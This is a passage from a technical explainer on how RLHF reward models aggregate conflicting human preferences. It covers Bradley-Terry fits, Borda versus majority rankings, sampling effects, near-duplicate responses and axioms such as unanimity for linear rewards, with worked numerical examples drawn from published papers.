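| Same, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

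Learning a distribution did not help by itself, because both versions favoured harmful replies more often than the standard model did when replies were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came from ranking by a low percentile. The distributions did detect the mixture of criteria. In the version with means and deviations, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict between two criteria, although the researchers created much of that conflict themselves. They also tested only how reward models score replies and did not train a chatbot on those scores.

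### Whether B is the better answer

B may be the better answer, because nearly half of the annotators rank A last and only five rank B last. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, B gets 140 points, A 110 and C 50. Dividing these totals by 200 gives the Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring the response that no group strongly opposes, and a developer with one model and many users should arguably want that response.

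In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin gives a more formal defence, arguing that rankings carry information about how strongly people feel. If someone ranks C between B and A, their preference between B and A is probably stronger than if they had ranked the two next to each other. His argument assumes that an observer has no prior reason to treat the options differently. Here, all 45 annotators who prefer B to A put C between them, but only 5 of the 55 who prefer A to B do so. One of Maskin's examples is almost identical, with 45% of voters ranking B ≻ C ≻ A and 55% ranking A ≻ B ≻ C.

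Kenneth Arrow's independence condition rules out this inference because it requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin's weaker condition also lets the ranking depend on how many options each person places between them. He proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several standard requirements. The weaker condition is less restrictive when there are only three options, as in the compromise example. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, notes that some rules for three candidates satisfy it but are far from Borda, and shows that this does not happen with four or more.

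The strength of this defence depends on the sizes of the gaps. Let t be the average gap in value between an annotator's first and second choices, and b the gap between the second and third, and suppose both are the same in every group. Replacing A with B lowers the value by t for each of 50 annotators and by t + b for each of 5, and raises it by t + b for each of the other 45. The net gain is 40b − 10t, so B has the higher average value if b is more than a quarter of t. Evenly spaced preferences easily meet this condition, but it fails if the people who want a plain yes find both longer answers almost equally useless. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' three-response case, the response with the highest Borda score has less than half the average value of the Condorcet winner.

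Annotators can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that 31 of the 50 annotators who rank A ≻ B ≻ C claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, so the fitted reward now ranks their favourite, A, first. Halpern and colleagues mention another classic objection, that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Voting theorists still disagree about Borda. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against Donald Saari's arguments for Borda.

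None of these arguments makes the reward model's predictions accurate. The model still predicts that 61% of annotators prefer B to A, when 45% do. A developer may have good reasons to choose B, but cannot justify the choice by claiming that most annotators prefer B to A. If developers instead want the majority's choice, relabelling each pair with its majority preference before training would restore A to first place.

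### When the Bradley–Terry model is exact

Pukdee and colleagues give conditions for the model to be exactly right, in terms of how the data arise. Let N(y, y') be the frequency with which y appears in the data as the preferred response and y' as the rejected one. An exact reward exists if and only if each response has a positive number h(y) such that

N(y, y') / N(y', y) = h(y) / h(y')

for every pair that annotators compare. The reward is then log h(y). In the compromise example, the ratio is 55/45 = 1.22 for A and B and 95/5 = 19 for B and C. An exact reward would therefore require 1.22 × 19 = 23.2 for A and C, but the true ratio is 1.22.

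One way to guarantee the condition is to draw the preferred response from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response from a distribution p₋, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. Then N(y, y') is proportional to p₊(y) · p₋(y'), and the ratio becomes

[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] / [p₊(y')/p₋(y')].

Setting h(y) = p₊(y)/p₋(y) satisfies the condition, so the exact reward is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Developers can create such data deliberately, for example by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones. An exact fit shows only that the reward captures the difference between the two sources. Whether people would agree with the reward depends on how well the sources match their preferences.

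Independence between the preferred and rejected responses is sufficient for an exact reward to exist, but not necessary. If annotators only compare A with B, the preferred response determines the rejected one, yet an exact reward still exists as long as annotators are not unanimous. Pukdee and colleagues prove a limited converse, that whenever an exact reward exists, some data set with independent draws has the same preference probabilities, though it need not be the one the developers collected.

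Pukdee and colleagues also warn about pairs in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one, which makes the two strongly dependent. Because the model can hold without independence, such pairs are a reason to check it but do not prove it wrong. They acknowledge that independence is difficult to test with data as complex as text.

When no exact reward exists, training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, a projection of the true preferences. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 possible responses. They began with preferences that had an exact reward, then altered them so that none existed but the projection stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both settings. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with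 the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones. In the compromise example, the projection puts B first, and its error stays at 16 points however many comparisons the developers collect.

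## How the choice of sampled responses changes the reward

In the compromise example, the fitted reward ranks the balanced paragraph (B) above the one-line yes (A) when all three responses are sampled equally often. If the list of warnings (C) is rare enough among the sampled responses, the reward fitted to the same 100 annotators' preferences ranks A first.

The fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, so the order of A and B depends on how often each is preferred to the sampled responses it is compared with.

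| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | A leads by 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | A leads by 0.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | B leads by 0.40 |

Let c be C's share of the sampled responses. Weighting each row by how often the opponent appears gives

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.05(1 − c) − 0.40c = 0.05 − 0.45c,

which is positive exactly when c is below 1/9. The split of the remaining samples between A and B does not affect the order.

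The next table shows the fitted gap when A and B are equally common. The last column gives A's share of the trained policy's A and B responses, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often.

| C's share of samples | r(A) − r(B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.11 | under 0.1% |
| 33% | −0.44 | 1% |
| 20% | −0.17 | 16% |
| 11.1% (1/9) | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.11 | 75% |
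| 1% | 0.18 | 86% |

The sampled responses usually come from the model in training or an earlier version of it, so c depends on what that model tends to produce. The reward's ranking of A and B can therefore reverse during training. Suppose developers start with equal shares and β = 0.1. The first policy produces B 99% of the time and almost never produces C. If they then collect new comparisons of that policy's responses, C's share is far below 1/9, and the new reward puts A ahead of B by 0.20. Training the original reference policy on the new reward gives a policy that produces A 88% of the time.

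A developer might reasonably want the reward to depend on which responses are sampled. If the samples come from the current model, a response's Borda score is its win rate against that model's responses, which is a sensible measure of improvement. But the same response's score can change as the model changes, and the score counts near-identical responses separately.

### Adding near-copies

Suppose the developers start with one response of each kind and add paraphrases of A that annotators find exactly as good as A. Six paraphrases bring the total to nine, so C's share is 1/9 and A and B tie. A seventh puts A ahead of B by 0.02. Adding seven paraphrases of B instead has the same effect, because each one is another opponent against which A does slightly better than B. A developer who added them to help B would therefore remove it from first place, whereas adding paraphrases of C would help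 B.

These additions also weaken Maskin's argument for Borda, which relies on the number of options someone ranks between A and B as a sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Paraphrasing C puts more options between A and B for 50 annotators (the 45 who rank B ≻ C ≻ A and the 5 who rank A ≻ C ≻ B) without changing the strength of their preferences.

### Why no sampling distribution is neutral

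The reversal is an instance of a theorem by Munos and colleagues. Let r^π be the reward that minimises the log-loss when both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from a distribution π. If r^π predicts the wrong preference probability for some pair y and y', then there is another distribution π' over the same responses for which r^π' has a different gap between y and y'. The learned reward gaps therefore depend on the sampling distribution unless the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly.

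The proof relies on the best reward predicting each response's average win rate correctly, which means that its errors on individual pairs cancel in that average. Munos and colleagues halve the share of every response except y' and give the freed share to y'. The error on y against y' now counts for more, so the errors no longer cancel and the old reward is no longer the best one.

In the compromise example, when A, B and C are sampled equally often, the best reward predicts that 39% of annotators prefer A to B, but 55% do. If B's share of the samples rises to two thirds and A and C fall to one sixth each, A's true average win rate is 54%, but the old reward predicts 46%. The best reward for the new shares predicts that 47% of annotators prefer A to B. It still ranks B first because C makes up one sixth of the samples.

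This argument shows only that some gap involving y changes, but the theorem's stronger claim, that the gap between y and y' changes, also holds. Because the errors for y must cancel, the error on y against y' can be no larger than the combined share of all the other responses divided by the share of y'. If the other responses are rare enough, this error falls below its original value, so the gap must change. Developers can therefore make the reward accurate on almost any one pair by rarely sampling other responses, but this makes errors elsewhere larger.

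Sampling also affects how good the trained policy can be for the average user. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures this by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the learned policy's average value. Without a KL constraint, the ratio for RLHF grows at least in proportion to how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in value. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially or have no upper limit, depending on how developers sample the response pairs. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so we can infer little from them about a typical one.

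### Leaving out a comparison

Developers can also influence the reward by never showing annotators a particular pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with the cycle example, in which two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When all three pairs are equally common, the best reward gives A, B and C the same score. If the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, the best reward scores A at 1.39, B at 0.69 and C at 0.

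| Omitted pair | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

The top response is always the one that would have lost the omitted comparison. If the A–C pair is omitted, β is 0.1 and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 99.9% of the time, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

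Pásztor and colleagues write that A ≻ B and B ≻ C hold "for all annotators", but their table shows only majorities. The annotators who rank B ≻ C ≻ A prefer B to A, and those who rank C ≻ A ≻ B prefer C to B. If everyone preferred A to B and B to C, every consistent annotator would also prefer A to C, and there would be no cycle. The paper's conclusion still holds, because the two majorities are enough to put A first.

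The two remaining pairs form no closed loop, so the reward fits both exactly and the training loss does not reveal the cycle. Only the missing comparison could reveal it. Sampling a pair less often, rather than omitting it, has a similar but milder effect. If annotators see the A–C pair half as often as each of the others, the scores for A, B and C are about 0.33, 0.17 and 0, and the same policy training produces A 82% of the time.

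Full rankings, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, cover every pair of responses in a set. They take more work to collect than a single favourite, but asking only for a favourite creates its own problem.

### Asking for one favourite among several

When annotators choose one favourite from a set S, the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives response y the probability

P(y | S) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

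where the sum runs over all responses z in S. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. It implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio between two responses' chances of being the favourite stays the same whatever else is in the set. Arrow's condition often goes by the same name, but it restricts how a voting rule combines rankings, whereas this one is an assumption about how people choose.

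Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* why the assumption is wrong for text. Suppose a model has to guess someone's favourite pet, and people split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added as a third option, IIA implies that each word gets a third of the choices. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would divide between "cat" and "feline".

One of their calculations shows how this misleads a reward model. Suppose 60% of people want a plain yes and 40% want warnings, and every query contains two equivalent ways of saying yes and one list of warnings. The people who want a yes split evenly, so each yes gets 30% of the choices and the warnings get 40%. To match these shares, the fitted reward scores the warnings log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than either yes. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the trained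 policy gives the warnings 90% of the time. If each query instead contains one yes and the warnings, the yes scores 0.41 higher than the warnings, and the same training produces a policy that gives the warnings less than 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the base model writes the responses in each query and people care only about which of two kinds a response belongs to. Let ζ be the share of the base model's responses that belong to the majority's preferred kind, and k the number of responses per query. For k of at least three, training on favourites makes the policy produce the minority's kind if the majority is smaller than

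(ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

This is the average share of the majority's kind in queries that contain both kinds. Equal scores predict that people choose each kind at a rate equal to its share of the query, so a kind they choose less often than that gets a lower score. If 80% of the base model's responses are of the majority's kind, the thresholds are as follows.

| Responses per query | Majority needed for the right order |
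|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 60% |
| 4 | more than 66% |
| 10 | more than 78% |

Any majority is enough for its preference to prevail when people compare two responses at a time. With larger queries, the majority's choices can be split among near-equivalent responses, and a base model that already favours what most people want makes this worse by producing more of them. The same failure occurs in direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy without a separate reward model.

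Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote mostly concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, choosing a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time whether a query contained two or four answers. When trained on pairs, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. When trained on queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher, and its accuracy on test pairs fell below 50%. This fits the theory, since GPT-4 wrote 75% of the answers in each of these queries but its answers were chosen only about 70% of the time. The experiment shows that a trained network can fail this way, but it used one main prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

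As a possible remedy, Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons. The obvious conversion, in which the favourite beats every other response in the query, does not help in the example above. The warnings beat a given yes in 40% of queries and lose to it in only 30%, so the fitted gap is still 0.29. People who chose the other yes also prefer the given yes to the warnings, but this preference is lost when only the favourite is recorded. Collecting full rankings and breaking them into pairs would recover the 60–40 split.

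Some training methods fail even with pairs of responses. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses the policy's own log-probability for each response as the reward. Suppose there are two kinds of response, with 10 equivalent messages of the first kind and M of the second, and 60% of people prefer the first kind. The policy should produce the first kind 60% of the time, but Xu and colleagues calculate that it does so with probability 15/(15 + M), which is 60% when M is 10 and 13% when M is 100. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, another method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

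### Making the reward robust to near-copies

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, a criterion for how voting rules should handle duplicates. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one clone should not change the result, except that another clone may take its place as winner. Borda fails this criterion. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that a voting rule that meets the criterion would also prevent the failure that Xu and colleagues attribute to IIA.

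Exact clones are rare in generated text, however, and passing Tideman's test gives little protection against near-clones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) studies three voting rules that pass the test, including instant-runoff voting. With four or more candidates, all three can fail if even a tiny fraction of voters rank another candidate between the near-clones. In real data from Scottish elections, figure skating and small deliberative panels, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

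Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward learning. They represent each response as a point, such as the vector that an embedding model computes from its text, and treat nearby points as near-copies. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response y' within ε of an existing response y has two effects:

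- y and y' receive scores within δ of each other;
- the score of every existing response changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the data reflect the true preference probabilities both before and after the addition. The usual log-loss does not satisfy the definition, even with a small penalty on the squared scores to fix the arbitrary constant. The proof uses three responses and a population in which 64% prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. Response a has the highest Borda score, but adding one exact copy of c puts b first, because most people prefer b to c but c to a. The compromise example shows that this reversal can happen without a cycle.

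Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the whole response space that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is

−Σ w(y) w(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of different responses, the second over single responses, and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty. In their illustration, the response space is a square with sides of length 1, and the sampled responses are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. This uneven split does little harm, since annotators value the two almost equally.

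The proof of robustness requires that each annotator's values change only gradually with distance in the response space. An embedding that put "it is safe" close to "it is not safe" would badly violate this requirement. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on the choice of distance measure and of the reference space whose volume determines the weights. Developers therefore have to decide which responses count as close, although they no longer have to find duplicates.

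That decision can determine which response ranks first in the compromise example. The weighted loss ranks responses by weighted Borda scores, so the threshold of 1/9 now applies to C's weight instead of its frequency. Paraphrasing A or B barely changes the weights, so it no longer reverses the order. But the order still depends on the size of the region around C, which the annotators' preferences do not determine. A ranks first if that region fills less than a ninth of the space, and B ranks first if it fills more.

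Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but adding near-copies moved art to the top. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies barely changed the averages. They used a high-dimensional unit cube as the response space and found similar results with other choices. They built the data to contain distinct groups of answers, and they draw no conclusion about how common near-copies are in real preference data.

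## When a reward model ranks a response below one that everyone likes less

Most of the counterexamples so far let each response's score be set independently. In a real reward model, a neural network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them. All responses share the same weights, so training can't raise one response's score without changing others. Under this restriction, a response can get a lower score than one that every annotator likes less.

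### Unanimity and majority consistency

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards of the form r(y) = θ · x_y, where x_y is the feature vector of response y and training chooses the weights θ. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with personal weights. They then apply two requirements from voting theory:

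- Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers y to y', then r(y) > r(y').
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, then the fitted reward must produce it too.

Even when the scores are unconstrained, the Bradley–Terry fit fails the second requirement. In the compromise example, it ranks B above A although 55% of annotators prefer A.

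A reward model that can give each response any score satisfies unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers y to y'. Any consistent annotator who prefers y' to a third response z must also prefer y to z, so y wins at least as often as y' against every z. Since y also always beats y' directly, it has the higher Borda score. The fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, so it puts y above y'.

### A unanimous preference reversed

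Suppose again that 60% of annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 40% rank C ≻ B ≻ A. The reward model has only two features, which we can think of as brevity and directness. The one-line yes (A) is at (2, 1), the balanced paragraph (B) at (1, 1) and the list of warnings (C) at (0, 0).

Ge and colleagues use these three points and add a near-copy of each. A′ and B′ are slightly longer than A and B. C′ is slightly longer than C but slightly more direct. The 60% have weights (1, 3), so they value brevity, and directness even more. The 40% have weights (−1, 0), so they prefer longer answers and don't care about directness.

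| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, the 60% because it is more direct and the 40% because it is longer. If annotators compare all 15 pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives brevity a weight of about 0.22 and directness about 0.09. C′ loses 0.022 for its extra length and gains 0.005 for its directness, so it scores below C. The fitted reward predicts that slightly under half of annotators prefer C′ to C, when all of them do. It also fails majority consistency, because the 60%'s ranking agrees with every majority and a reward with weights (1, 3) would produce that ranking.

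With free scores, training would simply raise the score of C′. Here it can adjust only two weights, and the other comparisons largely determine them. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is the average over pairs of

[σ(r(y) − r(y')) − P(y ≻ y')] · (x_y − x_y').

An error on a pair therefore affects the weights in proportion to the distance between the two responses. C and C′ are only 0.11 apart, while A and C are 2.24 apart.

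The proof uses copies that lie very close to the originals. As the copies approach the originals, their effect on the fit vanishes, and the weights approach those for A, B and C alone, (0.27, 0). These weights reproduce the best free scores for the three responses (0.54, 0.27 and 0) without using directness. If the copies are close enough, the fitted weights stay near this limit and C′ scores below C.

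The theorem covers a wide range of convex losses, including the hinge and exponential losses, so replacing the logistic loss with one of these does not avoid the problem. The published proof contains a small error, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out and describes as correctable. The proof gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would make that group prefer C to C′. In the table's example, any weights (1, t) with t above 2 work.

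The reversal has a modest effect on the policy here. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces C and C′ equally often, the trained policy produces C′ 84% as often as C.

### A limited budget for separating scores

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with just one annotator and three responses. Response a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 0) and c is at (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1). The responses are therefore worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to the annotator, who ranks them a ≻ c ≻ b.

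Without a limit on the size of the weights, training could bring the log-loss close to zero by multiplying the annotator's weights by a huge number. Hollender and Kraiczy require θ to have length 1. The annotator's weights, scaled to this length, are about (0.45, 0.89), but the weights of length 1 that minimise the log-loss are about (0.998, 0.055).

| Comparison | Score gap with the annotator's weights | Score gap with the best-fitting weights |
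|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| a over c | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| c over b | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Total loss | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The best-fitting weights rank b above c, although the only annotator prefers c. Two of the three comparisons involve large differences in the first feature, so turning θ towards that feature widens both of their gaps by more than 0.5 and lowers the third gap by only 0.14. Hollender and Kraiczy liken the limit on θ's length to a budget, whose allocation depends most on comparisons in common directions or between responses that are far apart.

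If annotators disagree, the loss limits the weights. A disputed pair with a score gap of m contributes both log(1 + e^(−m)) and log(1 + e^m), so a large gap in either direction makes the loss large. When the disputed pairs cover every direction in feature space, no weight can grow without limit, so Ge and colleagues need no explicit constraint in their example.

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four responses are enough for a counterexample, because the proof needs a near-copy of only one of the original three. Three responses are too few if their features do not lie on a line, because two weights can then produce any score gaps among them.

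Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of human annotators are rarely unanimous, and therefore treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of guiding comparisons with written principles, motivates this choice. A response could then be better than another by every principle and still get a lower score. This interpretation makes unanimity more plausible, but it assumes that each principle corresponds to a fixed direction in the model's features.

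### More flexible rewards

The problem persists with more flexible reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a counterexample for polynomials of any fixed degree d, using d(d + 1) + 2 responses (8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10). Two thirds of annotators want more of feature u, and one third want more of feature v. Apart from one near-copy, responses with more u have less v, so a reward function can satisfy the majority by penalising v.

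These responses are placed so that −u − v matches the best scores exactly, and there are enough of them that no other polynomial of that degree does. The near-copy has slightly more of both features than the original, so everyone prefers it, but the fitted reward scores it lower. Majority consistency also fails in this example.

A similar result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. The proof uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and 1,683 for a width of 10. By the same formula, a width of 1,000 would take about 1.5 billion responses, each compared with all the others. Fewer responses might be enough, but counts this large make the result weak evidence about large networks. It shows that every size of network fails on some set of preferences, not that a large network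 will fail on a realistic data set. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors are in general position (no exact coincidences, such as three on one line). With 768 features, it can rank up to 769 such responses in any order, so it can produce any ranking of the handful of responses to a single prompt. The restriction to linear rewards matters mainly because the same weights must rank responses to many prompts.

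### Choosing comparisons that restore unanimity

Developers can also restore unanimity by changing which responses annotators compare. In the linear model, whether an annotator prefers y to y' depends only on the direction of x_y − x_y'. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all the difference vectors have the same length. At least two annotators must have weights that point in different directions, or the loss may have no minimum.

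By symmetry, each annotator's contribution to the loss then depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the annotator's weights. Suppose the reward falls in some direction that every annotator prefers. Some rotation of θ towards that direction brings it closer to every annotator's weights. This lowers each contribution to the loss, so the original θ was not optimal.

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss, which doesn't change anyone's preferences. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Even with uniform directions, unanimity can fail if the lengths vary.

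Majority consistency can fail even with ideal comparisons, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If two groups have different weights, majority consistency requires the reward to use only the larger group's weights, so a tiny change in group sizes around 50% would reverse the outcome. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two groups.

### Enforcing the requirements directly

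Ge and colleagues prove that relabelling each pair with its majority preference before training restores majority consistency. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent alignment projects already reduce annotators' choices to majority labels. But no method that uses only the majority preferences can guarantee unanimity with linear rewards.

The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight each have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the ninth has all four features equal to 1/5. Majorities prefer the ninth to each of the others, but no linear reward can put it first, because its score is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight and one of the other eight scores exactly that value.

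At least one of the other eight responses must therefore rank above the ninth. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues find a set of rankings by five annotators that produces the same majorities but in which everyone prefers the ninth to that response. A method that uses only majorities gives the same ranking for every set, so whichever response it puts above the ninth, it violates unanimity for one of the sets.

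Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences and fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority comparisons. The rule satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking.

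Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each response an adjustment s_y, so that r(y) = θ · x_y + s_y. They use linear programming to find the smallest total adjustment, Σ|s_y|, for which

r(y) − r(y') ≥ η

whenever everyone, or a majority, prefers y to y'. Here η is a small positive margin, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If the majorities form cycles, they first drop enough majority preferences to break them, without dropping any unanimous ones. A solution always exists because the adjustments can produce any ranking.

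The adjustments apply only to responses in the training data, so a deployed reward model must use θ alone. The smallest total adjustment does not always give the best θ. In one of their examples, one annotator ranks four responses that have a single feature. From best to worst, the feature values are −1, −2, 60 and −3. Minimising the adjustments makes the weight negative, which reverses four of the six pairwise preferences once the adjustments are removed. A positive weight would reverse only two. Their second program therefore adds a penalty, λ Σ max(0, η − θ · (x_y − x_y')), for preferences that the weights alone do not satisfy by the required margin.

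They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for helping groups find common ground. In this data, panels of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features from a pretrained text encoder. The table gives the share of preferences that the weights alone reversed.

| Method | Unanimous | Other majorities | All |
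|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest adjustment | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Smallest adjustment with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The penalised program lost its advantage on unanimous preferences when the researchers compressed the features. With 500 features, it reversed 5.07% of unanimous preferences, compared with 3.34% for the Bradley–Terry fit. With 150 features, it reversed 9.26%, compared with 8.34%. The penalised program still reversed fewer preferences overall, 13.3% against 20.5% with 500 features and 23.5% against 25.7% with 150.

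The large gap on majority preferences arises partly because the linear programs are designed to satisfy majorities, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit also depends on how large those majorities are. The comparison may also put Bradley–Terry at a disadvantage. All three methods had the same limit on their weights, but the linear programs needed a margin of only 0.00001, while a Bradley–Terry fit often needs much larger margins. Its optimiser also stopped after at most 100 iterations. Because the researchers measured reversals on the same preferences they used for fitting, the results do not show which method would rank new responses better.

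### Richer features and cycles

Extra features give a linear reward more ways to fit unanimous preferences, but they also let the model distinguish responses whose preferences form a cycle. Dong and colleagues describe this trade-off by splitting the loss. Let φ(y) be the features of y, and let P_φ(y ≻ y') be the average preference probability over all pairs of responses with the same features as y and y'. If L(r) is the expected loss of a reward that depends only on these features, and L* is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, then

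L(r) − L* = E[KL(P ‖ P_φ)] + E[KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')))].

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit P_φ, the average of P over pairs with the same features. We derive the formula by splitting log(P/σ) into log(P/P_φ) + log(P_φ/σ). The last logarithm depends only on the features, so we can replace the P that multiplies it with P_φ when we take the average.

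In the cycle example, the excess loss of 0.057 nats is all embedding loss if the features don't distinguish A from C, and all agreement cost if they distinguish all three responses.

The compromise example shows that richer features can lower the total loss and still make the ranking worse. The table gives the lowest achievable loss, in nats per comparison, depending on which groups of responses the features distinguish.

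| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.168 | 0 | 0.168 | All equal |
| A from the other two | 0.165 | 0 | 0.165 | A, then B and C equal |
| C from the other two | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | A and B equal, then C |
| All three | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 | B, A, C |

A reward model whose features distinguish all three responses has the lowest loss, but it ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A. A model whose features are the same for B and C ranks A first, but its loss is more than twice as high. This example has no Condorcet cycle, so cycles are not the only reason that a lower loss can come with less agreement with the majority.

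Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at least twice the mean squared difference between P and P_φ, plus a term that grows with the frequency of cycles. As features become richer, the first part never rises and a lower bound on the second never falls, though the second part itself need not rise at every step. The result applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than P_φ, and assumes that each richer set of features preserves every distinction the previous set made.

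Training the features and the reward together may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues analyse a process that repeatedly fits a reward and then shifts the sampled responses towards those with higher scores. This process can settle only when every response still in the data has the same score. The total excess loss rose in a ten-round simulation with synthetic preferences.

They also measured both terms on three real data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' replies in conversations). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and used two pretrained text encoders to compute features. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

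Dong and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because a reward with the extra features can still give the same scores as before. A rise in the measured total must therefore come from the fitting procedure. The reward models were fitted by gradient descent with steadily shrinking steps, which may have stopped short of the optimum.

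## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

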